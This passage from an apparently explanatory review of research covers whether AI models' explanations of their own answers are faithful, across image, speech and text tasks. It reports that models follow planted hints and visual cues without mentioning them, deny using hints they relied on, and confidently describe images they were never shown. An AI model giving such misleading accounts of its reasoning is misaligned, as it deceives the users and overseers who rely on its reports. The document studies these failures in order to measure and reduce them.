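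In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's reasoning describes a picture incorrectly. They had Claude 4 Sonnet sort each sentence of the reasoning into perception or inference and check the perception sentences against the picture. On 300 examples, Claude's agreement with human annotators was 0.93 for the sorting and 0.69 for the checking, where 1 is perfect. On one benchmark, Claude judged 8.4 per cent of the perception sentences from ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, to be wrong.

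The researchers then had a second model flag wrong sentences so that ThinkLite-VL could rewrite them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the flagging, the error rate fell to 1.7 per cent and the accuracy of the final answers rose from 35.0 to 39.7 per cent. When an open Qwen model did it, the error rate fell to 2.1 per cent, but accuracy also fell, to 32.0 per cent. Descriptions with fewer errors did not reliably lead to better answers, perhaps because the answers did not always depend on them.

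In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers of two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, depend on the parts of a picture they zoom in on while reasoning. When the researchers replaced the enlarged region with a wrong one and left the written reasoning unchanged, accuracy on V* Bench fell by only 1.1 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner, too little to rule out chance. Accuracy fell by 13.1 and 8.2 points when they instead put mistakes into the written reasoning.

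They concluded that the models largely ignored the visual evidence. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that swapping the enlarged region had little effect on the answer when the models still had the whole picture and their written reasoning stayed fixed. If a model had already written "the umbrella is red" after zooming in, the enlarged region could have shaped the answer through that sentence, and swapping the region afterwards would not reveal it.

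Stronger evidence comes from a separate check in which GPT-4o received only the enlarged regions. It could answer 59 per cent of the questions from DeepEyes's regions and 41 per cent from Pixel-Reasoner's, so many of the regions did not contain what the question required. The researchers then trained a model with a reward for choosing small regions that contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o could answer 76 per cent of the questions from this model's regions, and the effect of swapping regions rose to 3.7 points.

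Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images they had not attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. On six benchmarks, four such models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy without the images, and their reasoning looked no different from reasoning about a real picture. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, outscored radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark. A model's fluent description of an X-ray is therefore not evidence that it used the image.

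The figure of 70 to 80 per cent does not allow for guessing. On questions with four options, a model that normally scores 75 per cent would keep a third of its accuracy by choosing at random. The figure also depends on the prompt, since accuracy fell markedly when the researchers told models that the image was missing and asked them to guess. A model that can answer without the image may still use it when it is available, like the first invented model in the table. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a single response cannot show whether the model relied on the image, so it compares responses with and without the image.

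### Influences that the explanation leaves out

Researchers can also plant a misleading cue and check whether the explanation mentions it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used 100 questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint naming an answer, and others were in the picture, such as a thicker box around one object. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason mentioned the cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. Even these reasoning models mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones.

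Longer reasoning can reveal what influenced a model's answer, but it can also hide it. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 18 models in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* and found that they often favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps. Models trained to reason referred to misleading text hints more openly, but when their answer followed the hint, their long explanations could still appear to be based on the picture.

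Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, counted visual and textual cues separately. They used 50 pictures of coloured polygons about which Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly when there was no cue. When marks in the picture endorsed a wrong answer, the model gave that answer 44 times, and in 40 of those cases it did not mention the marks. When the researchers added a text hint for the same wrong answer, the model gave it 49 times and failed to mention any cue only 6 times. More of the explanations now mentioned a cue, but the model was wrong more often, and 41 of the 49 explanations still did not mention the marks.

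Asking for more disclosure did not improve the answers. On 40 of the pictures, a prompt that asked the model to cite visual evidence and acknowledge cues reduced silent errors from 6 to 0, but the model still gave the wrong answer 39 times.

Results from small runs on commercial models varied widely. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. Google's gemini-3.5-flash-lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned them every time. The tasks differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies, but they show that a commercial model was still influenced by cues it didn't mention in late 2026.

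### Misreading a picture or misreporting a reason

An explanation can misdescribe an image and still be faithful, meaning that it accurately reports how the chatbot reached its answer. Suppose a sign in a hotel's photograph reads "pool closed", the caption below the photograph reads "pool open all year", and the chatbot answers, "Yes, the sign says the pool is open." If the chatbot misread the sign and relied on that reading, its explanation is faithful despite the error. If it took the answer from the caption, the explanation misreports both the sign's wording and the source of the answer.

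Models often misread images. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) attributes 67.0 per cent of the errors it examined to poor perception, and *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes 51.3 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on a mathematics benchmark to the same cause. *Do You See Me* (2025) found misreadings even in correct answers, in 29.0 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.5's correct responses.

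A model that perceives an image accurately may still give an unfaithful account of its reasoning. On *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), which uses pairs of pictures with several differences, GLM-4.5V scored 92.5 per cent for detecting the differences but only 58.3 per cent for the faithfulness of its reasoning. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes models that attended to the right part of the picture but still answered wrongly.

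To tell the two faults apart, a researcher has to test perception separately. *What MLLMs Learn about When They Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) does this for mathematics problems by asking what the diagram shows and, separately, posing the problem in text alone. In the pool example, the researcher can ask two questions in new conversations, repeating each about twenty times because the answers may vary.

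| "What does the sign say?", photograph only | "Is the pool open?", caption removed | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Open" | "Yes" | The chatbot misread the sign, and its explanation may be faithful |
| "Closed" | "No" | The caption changed the answer, and the explanation left it out |
| "Closed" | "Yes" | The chatbot can read the sign but does not apply it to the question |

In the first case, the caption might also have been enough to produce the answer. Changing the caption to "closed for the winter" would test this. In the second case, the caption might have altered how the chatbot read the sign, so the researcher should also ask the chatbot to read the sign with the caption in place. If the reply is now "open", the explanation described a real misreading but left out its cause.

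Researchers can also check an explanation by altering what it cites. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) automates this by extracting the visual details from a model's explanation, editing them out of the picture and comparing the new answer and explanation with the originals. It found substantial gaps in faithfulness across 120 questions and several models. If the researcher paints over the sign and the chatbot still cites it, the explanation did not come from the photograph. If the chatbot answers "yes" again but now cites the caption, the result is inconclusive, because either source could have been enough to produce that answer.

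The polygon experiment lacked a perception test of this kind. Rahimiakbar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model failed to detect the marks as marks or detected them and did not report them. Either way, the explanation omitted something that changed the answer, but a prompt that asks for fuller disclosure can help only if the model can identify the marks.

### Speech and video

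Choosing units is even harder for speech and video. A transcript divides speech into words but loses tone and pauses, which the answer may have depended on. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so hiding one removes almost no information.

*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) treats it as an open question whether findings about text models hold for models that process sound. It combines three kinds of change to the audio with established ways of corrupting written reasoning, so that researchers can compare their effects.

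Two of the six benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues used consist of questions about video clips. On both, the models' accuracy without the video was greater than the gain in accuracy from adding it. This result doesn't show whether a chatbot's explanation names the moments in the clip that its answer depended on. A researcher could test that by changing the event the explanation cites in every frame where it is visible, leaving the rest of the clip alone, and asking the question again.

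## Testing what a chatbot says about its own reasons

Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, and it will reply in ordinary words. The hotel review classifier can't do this, so a person has to read its explanation from the weights that produced the score. A chatbot's explanation of its answer is another output of the same system, so it can differ between attempts and can be false.

Asking a chatbot for a reason can change its answer, whereas reading a linear classifier's weights can't. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ChatGPT could judge 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It was right 92 per cent of the time when it gave only a verdict, 88 per cent when the prompt also told it to score each word afterwards, and 85 per cent when it had to score the words first. Differences this small could be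 chance on 100 sentences.

### Early findings

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that features of a prompt, such as a suggested answer, can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes this as the foundational demonstration for modern language models, and reports later cases in which reasoning models denied seeing a hint they had demonstrably used.

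Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score each word's importance from −1 to 1, to three decimal places. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used on average only 2.72 different scores per sentence when it scored the words before giving its verdict, and 5.69 when it scored them afterwards. Most were round values such as 0.5 and 0.75, which look more like a person's rough ratings than the results of a calculation.

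On standard deletion tests, ChatGPT's own scores did about as well as LIME and as deleting one word at a time, although the three methods produced very different rankings. This is weak evidence for the self-explanations, because removing a single word seldom changed ChatGPT's stated confidence, so good and bad rankings would get nearly the same result. The self-explanations did take much less computation, since ChatGPT gave its scores along with its answer, whereas LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences and about 20 minutes per explanation.

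### Removing what the model says mattered

If a chatbot says that certain words decided its answer, a researcher can hide those words and ask again. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had models list the words they needed to answer, then replaced those words with a redaction marker. The explanation passed if the model then answered "unknown". In a second version, the model did the redacting. In a third, it edited the text to try to reverse its own answer.

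In one test, Llama 2 rejected a candidate for a senior software job. When researchers asked for an edit of five words or fewer that would reverse the decision, the model replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. They then gave it the edited CV in a new conversation, and it accepted the candidate. The new conversation is essential. In the old one, the request for an acceptable CV would still be in the model's context, and that alone could lead it to accept.

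Results depended on the model, the task and the form of explanation. On film reviews, the most faithful explanations were edits for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redacted text for Falcon 40B. The largest Llama 2 model's edits worked only on film reviews, and its word lists worked only on two of the other three tasks. These models are several years old. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were consistently better at proposing edits that changed their own answers, with each doubling in size associated with a rise of 12 percentage points.

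A successful edit shows that the change was enough to reverse the answer, but not that the biology degree caused the rejection, because a strong new qualification might outweigh an unrelated weakness. A model that judges CVs much as people do could also pass by using general knowledge of what recruiters want, without any knowledge of itself.

Failures are harder to interpret. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy note that another prompt or another sample might have produced an explanation that passed. The model may also be able to reach the same answer using other clues. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) write in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models may keep predicting a sentiment after every word expressing it has been removed. If a chatbot says it called the hotel review fake because of "perfect" and "amazing", but still calls it fake with those words hidden, its explanation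 may have been false. The explanation may also have been true of the first answer, with the chatbot relying on another clue for the second.

### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

A researcher can test a chatbot's explanation by adding something to the input, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the addition. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" when the sentence says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

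The original version of this test looked only at insertions that changed the answer, and counted how often the explanation mentioned them. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) objected that a useful explanation must also leave out what did not matter. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) therefore proposed the phi-CCT, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts: whether the insertion changed the answer, and whether the explanation mentioned it. It can be calculated from four counts:

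φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The explanations mentioned a of the insertions that changed the answer and omitted the other b. They mentioned c of the insertions that did not change it and omitted the other d. The table compares two invented models on 100 insertions, half of which changed the answer.

| Invented model | Mentions, answer changed | Mentions, answer unchanged | Original test | Phi-CCT |
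|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Repeats nearly everything | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0 |

The original test prefers the model that repeats nearly everything, although its explanations give no clue to which insertions mattered.

The phi-CCT still tests only the inserted words, not whatever else in the question influenced the answer. An explanation can also mention an inserted word without giving it as a reason. For example, it might repeat that Jordan "secretly stayed late" without saying that this affected the verdict. Cheah and colleagues detect mentions by matching forms of the inserted word, so they would miss a paraphrase such as "without telling anyone". They also set the temperature to zero, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that samples its answers.

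Hints can have much larger effects than single words. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) began each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three small open models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22 per cent. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent. The explanations therefore left out the main cause of many answers.

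### Predicting answers to related cases

A hint test can expose an unfaithful explanation only if the model follows the hint. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests will stop working as models improve, because fewer models will follow the hints. That may be premature, since at least one commercial model of late 2026 still followed visual cues without mentioning them. A more basic limitation is that hint tests show what an explanation omits, but not whether it tells the reader anything useful.

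Mayne and colleagues measured how useful an explanation is by testing whether it helps someone predict the model's next answer. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven data sets, covering heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Nearly all the cases came from real records, whereas earlier studies had invented their altered cases, so odd combinations of features were less likely.

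For each of the 7,000 pairs, one of 18 models answered a yes-or-no question about the first case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The models under study included members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and A₁ is their accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

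NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.78 to 0.84, the gain is 0.06/0.22, or about 27 per cent of the possible improvement. A gain of 100 per cent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations lowered accuracy.

Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent, or 4 to 11 percentage points in plain accuracy. The result held when the researchers gave the predictors the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

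The gain varied widely between subjects. It was 43 per cent for diabetes but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and data set the explanations did not help at all. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

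Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the second answer wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6 to 9 per cent for the commercial models they listed. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers concluded that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts and were not hiding social bias.

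Some of these failures may come from randomness, because each model answered each question only once. The researchers questioned two models repeatedly and calculated the gain for a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. It was 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma-3-27B, compared with actual gains of 36 and 35 per cent, so most of the shortfall has other causes. But if the predictors were right about 70 per cent of the time without explanations, as the published gains roughly imply, even that ideal predictor would miss about 7 per cent of Qwen's answers and 3 per cent of Gemma's. A few explanations would therefore seem misleading even if all of them were accurate.

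All the main results come from binary questions built from tables. A patient's record, for example, has a short list of features, and an explanation can identify which of them mattered. There is no such list when a user asks a chatbot why it recommended one hotel over another, and Mayne and colleagues describe extending their measure to free text as an open problem.

### Self-knowledge or a good guess

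An explanation might help a predictor only because it is a sensible account of the case that any competent model could have written. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family.

| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations | Difference in points |
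|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations from other models did, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. But explanations from other models provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was available to any good reader of the case.

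Karvonen and colleagues tested for the same advantage in another way and did not find it. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict which edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples about Qwen. They then repeated the experiment with the roles reversed. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. Their prompts were much closer to ordinary chatbot use than patient records are.

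The two results are compatible because one concerns explanations that models wrote without special training, and the other concerns yes-or-no predictions by two small models after training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that any special access might show up only with more training data, or might be fragile. Either way, a chatbot's account of itself deserves about as much confidence as an account by another capable model that has seen the same input and answer, and perhaps slightly more.

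### Can a self-explanation be faithful at all?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reasons a model gives for an answer cannot reflect the weights or internal activity that produced it. When a user asks for a reason, the model runs again and predicts more text without looking up either one. The same is true when the user asks for the answer and the reason in a single prompt. Sarkar calls these reasons "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they describe, and contrasts them with LIME and SHAP, which he considers grounded in the model's actual behaviour.

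Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said they were. Sarkar proposes that a chatbot asked for an explanation should first say that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

When a transformer writes a reason in the same conversation, its attention layers can draw on the internal activity it computed for the earlier text, which may include some of what led to the answer. Sarkar's argument is therefore too quick to assume that this information is out of reach, though experiments are needed to show whether the model uses it. The contrast with LIME is also less sharp than Sarkar suggests, because LIME doesn't use a model's internal activity either. People trust LIME because it predicts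 how the output changes when the input changes, and a written reason can be tested the same way. On Mayne and colleagues' questions, self-explanations predicted these changes to a limited degree.

If an explanation leaves out the expert's opinion, the model may have ignored the opinion while explaining, or used it without naming it. The text is the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh tried to tell them apart by looking inside the models. Researchers often claim to have found such hidden use when they can locate the relevant information inside the network, or when altering it changes what the model writes. Eftekharizadeh argues that neither finding is enough to show this, and that anyone making the claim should say in advance which result would refute it.

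One of his own experiments illustrates the reason. He identified a pattern of internal activity that represented which option the expert had named, and altered it while the model was explaining. He then repeated this with a control pattern fitted to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's choice. In the strongest case, altering the control pattern produced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect of altering the real one, so most of the effect came from disturbing the network. None of the three models in the main analysis passed its control test. A fourth passed on one measure, but the real and control alterations differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret.

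Eftekharizadeh concludes only that it is "not established" that these models use the hint while explaining. A different method might still detect it, so his results don't support Sarkar's stronger claim that a faithful self-explanation is impossible. They do show how easily a researcher could believe they had found one.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that most tests of faithfulness assume that a model gives the same answer to the same input, that it treats similar inputs similarly, and that each part of the input contributes separately. Chatbots violate all three assumptions. Their answers vary between runs, a missing comma can change an answer, and an answer may depend on what the chatbot learned in training rather than on the input. Even asking for an explanation can affect the verdict, as may have happened with ChatGPT's film reviews.

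Researchers can deal with much of this by asking each question repeatedly and making harmless edits, such as removing a comma, to measure how much the answer varies with wording. Karvonen and colleagues sampled each prompt 30 times and counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. The hardest case is a model that falls back on its general knowledge when a researcher removes something, because researchers can't tell by repeating the question whether the original answer came from that knowledge or from what was removed.

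Herrewijnen and colleagues also want researchers to ask whether explanations help people act. They suggest treating a chatbot's reasons as arguments for a person to weigh. A doctor, for example, might read the evidence for and against each diagnosis and then decide. They add that researchers would still need to test for faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Whether people trust such explanations too much is a separate question.

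### Reasoning written before the answer

Unlike a reason written afterwards, step-by-step reasoning can influence the answer. In Hong and Roth's experiment, it also helped predictors far more than reasons written after the answer, which raised the share of correct predictions by only 3 to 4 percentage points. In one example, the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine, but the question was about an Office of Eastern Medicine. Without help, the predictor guessed that the model would answer with a date. With the model's reasoning, which included the observation that the passage mentioned only the Western office, the predictor correctly guessed that the model would give no answer.

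Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, nevertheless argue that a model's written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments for one option, and those arguments might then determine its answer. The written steps would be true but incomplete.

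*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that written reasoning can influence a model's answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. On analytical and commonsense problems, models trained to imitate another model's reasoning relied heavily on the reasoning they wrote. Instruction-tuned models and other reasoning models often used their written reasoning to justify an answer they had already chosen.

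Researchers test reasoning in two main ways. Contextual tests change the text. They cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or replace it with dots, and expect the original answer to become less likely. They may also reword the reasoning, in which case the answer should stay the same. Parametric tests change the model instead. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) splits the reasoning into steps, trains the model to forget the content of one step, and asks the question again. If the answer changes, the model probably relied on that knowledge. One resulting score is the share of steps that matter:

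F = (steps whose removal changes the answer) / (all steps)

If forgetting two of five steps changes the answer, F is 0.4.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how the two kinds of test relate. The researchers sampled several pieces of reasoning for each question, scored them on one test, trained a model to produce reasoning like the highest-scoring piece, and measured the model on the other tests. They used three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

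| Trained on | Measured on | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|
| a contextual test | the parametric test | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| the parametric test | a contextual test | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| a contextual test | a different contextual test | 96 of 144 (67%) |

The researchers recommend the parametric test as the more reliable training target. The scores in the first two rows are too close to support that recommendation on their own, although training on some contextual tests improved the parametric score much more than training on others. The last row shows the risk of relying on a single contextual test. Training on inserted mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 comparisons, probably because the rewording test rewards a model for staying consistent, while the other tests reward it for reacting to changes.

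A model can also score higher because its stated reasoning fits its answer better, which doesn't establish that the reasoning is a truer account of how it chose. For example, before training, one model chose a spa trip as the best way to improve health, but wrote that spas mainly offer beauty treatments and stress relief and might not improve general health. After training, it chose the same option and wrote that rest is good for health. Sun and colleagues say that there is no gold standard, and that they measured how far the tests agree, not whether the tests are right.

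Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues checked the parametric test in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* by making models forget irrelevant facts or text with its words shuffled. The models still received substantial faithfulness scores, so some changed answers must come from general damage to the model. A researcher who uses this test should subtract the score from such a control, much as Eftekharizadeh did with scrambled labels.

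### Training models to give better reasons

If developers can measure whether a model's explanations are faithful, they can reward the model for faithful ones. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well it lets someone else predict the model's behaviour. For example, a model might say that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". This would be a bad policy, but an auditor could use an accurate statement of it to find where the model refuses too much or too little.

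Cheah and colleagues rewarded Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B for mentioning an inserted word when it had changed the answer and for not mentioning it when it had not. Half the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would get only half the reward. The phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. With hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it reached 0.66 and 0.61. If a model also mentions half the insertions, a phi-CCT of 0.66 means it chooses correctly whether to mention an insertion 83 per cent of the time, and 0.40 means 70 per cent.

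The researchers also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this but still tended to give generic replies when asked to explain an answer, which suggests that recognising an influence and disclosing it are separate skills.

The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but much less to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.18 on hints, but Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model showed transfer from hints to random words. A developer who trains a chatbot to admit that a user's opinion swayed it therefore can't assume that it will admit to other influences. The researchers also recorded, before training, which insertions changed the answer, and did not update these records afterwards. They point out that part of the gain in the main result may have come from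 the models' answers drifting towards those records, rather than from better disclosure.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of investigations into the causes of their own behavior, then tested them on a kind of influence that the training had not targeted. In the test, a user described a personal dispute, said who they thought was in the wrong and asked for a verdict. The table shows how often each model attributed its verdict to the user's opinion. The last column shows the correlation calculated from those rates.

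| Model | When the opinion had mattered | When it had not | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84% | 82% | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61% | 31% | 0.30 |

The small model learned to cite the user's opinion as a reason almost regardless of whether it had mattered. The first column alone would make the training look like a great success. The large model learned, to some extent, to distinguish cases where the opinion had mattered from cases where it hadn't. On a wider range of behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong.

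This kind of training also changes the model, so its explanations of itself may describe an earlier version. Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent this in Qwen3-8B by penalising any change in how it responded to ordinary chat. Its behaviour stayed almost the same, but the penalty did not make its predictions about itself more accurate. A developer could therefore add such training as the last step before release with little effect on how the chatbot answers everything else.

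## Delivering explanations through dialogue

A customer whose bank has refused a loan might ask a chatbot two questions. "Why did the credit model turn me down?" is about another model, which the chatbot can analyze before it replies. "Why did you tell me to try a smaller lender?" is about the chatbot's earlier answer. Both replies could be called conversational explanations, but they go wrong in different ways. In the first case, the analysis may be wrong or the chatbot may misreport it. In the second, there may be no analysis, and the answer may depend on anything earlier in the conversation, including text that the customer can't see.

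### One question through TalkToModel

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for asking questions about classifiers that work on tabular data. In one example, the classifier predicts diabetes from eight features, and a user asks how important body mass index is for patients over 30.

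A language model first translates the question into a short command, roughly "keep patients with age above 30, then rank BMI". A grammar lists the permitted operations and feature names, and the system blocks any token that would break it, so the system can always run the command. The system then runs the command on the classifier and finds that BMI has an average rank of 2.86 out of 8. Finally, it inserts the result into a prewritten template. The reply includes the group of patients, the average rank with a margin of error, and a description of BMI as "highly important".

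TalkToModel also chooses the explainer. It runs LIME with four bandwidths and Kernel SHAP, makes small random changes to each explanation's top-ranked features, and keeps the explanation for which these changes move the prediction most. The chosen explanation is the best of the five candidates, but all five could be poor.

The translation step can fail too. On questions that crowd workers had reworded, the best parser produced exactly the right command 64 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the data set. If the command is wrong, the reply may correctly answer a different question. The template repeats the group that was analysed, so a user can at least notice if the group is wrong.

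Other mismatches are harder to notice. The user in the example next asks which two features matter more than BMI "for these people". The system reuses the filter from the previous question and lists the top two features. That answers the question only because BMI ranks about third. If BMI had ranked second, the list would have included it.

### Replacing the parts with one language model

*INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts this design to text classifiers, such as one that flags offensive tweets. Separate models classify the tweet, interpret the user's question and write reasons for the classification. If two interpretations of a question score highly, the system asks the user which one they meant.

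Most of InterroLang's replies still come from templates, but a second language model writes its free-text reasons. This model receives the tweet and the classifier's label, and writes why the label fits. It has no access to the classifier's workings, so its reason may be plausible but would be the same however the classifier had reached the label.

In *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), one language model interprets the question, performs the task, explains its answer and replies. Its free-text reasons are therefore self-explanations and need the same tests as any others. The system still uses templates to present results from tools such as LIME and integrated gradients. Asking the model to name the operation before filling in the details raised the parsing accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 65 to 82 per cent.

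*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the templates as well. Its language model chooses among 11 functions, such as "explain this prediction" or "show what would change it", and writes the reply from the function's output. It chose the right function for 86 per cent of single questions. In long conversations, it chose correctly for 92.5 per cent of 40 questions on one topic and 96 per cent of 31 questions on another. The paper also includes a conversation in which TalkToModel misunderstood the word "it" and SimXAI did not.

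### What free wording can add

For an explanation in words to be correct, the analysis has to describe the model correctly and the words have to describe the analysis correctly. A template is unlikely to misstate the analysis, because it copies each number and direction into a fixed sentence. It can still overstate a result, since somebody has to decide in advance which ranks count as "highly important", but a developer can find and correct that wording once. The drawbacks are that replies sound stiff and every new kind of question needs a new template.

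Freely worded explanations can address unexpected questions and read better, but they put the second link at risk. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested this link on 400 adverse decisions, such as refused loans. They gave five language models the three most influential features in each decision, with their SHAP values, and had the models write explanations for the people affected. The table shows how often these explanations correctly stated the features' values, directions of influence and order of importance.

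| Model writing the explanation | Value | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The mistakes were systematic. In 86 per cent of the errors of direction, the explanation presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In one data set, SHAP showed that having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated longer experience as more favourable. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o mini gave the correct direction of the most important feature for 37 per cent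 of women, compared with 70 per cent of men.

Some explanations also contained claims with no basis in the analysis. The prompt stated that the decision model had not used students' health, yet several language models gave poor health as a reason for the decision. When all three top features counted in a student's favour, two models described some of them as risks, and one explanation addressed to a student who had never failed a class mentioned past "challenges".

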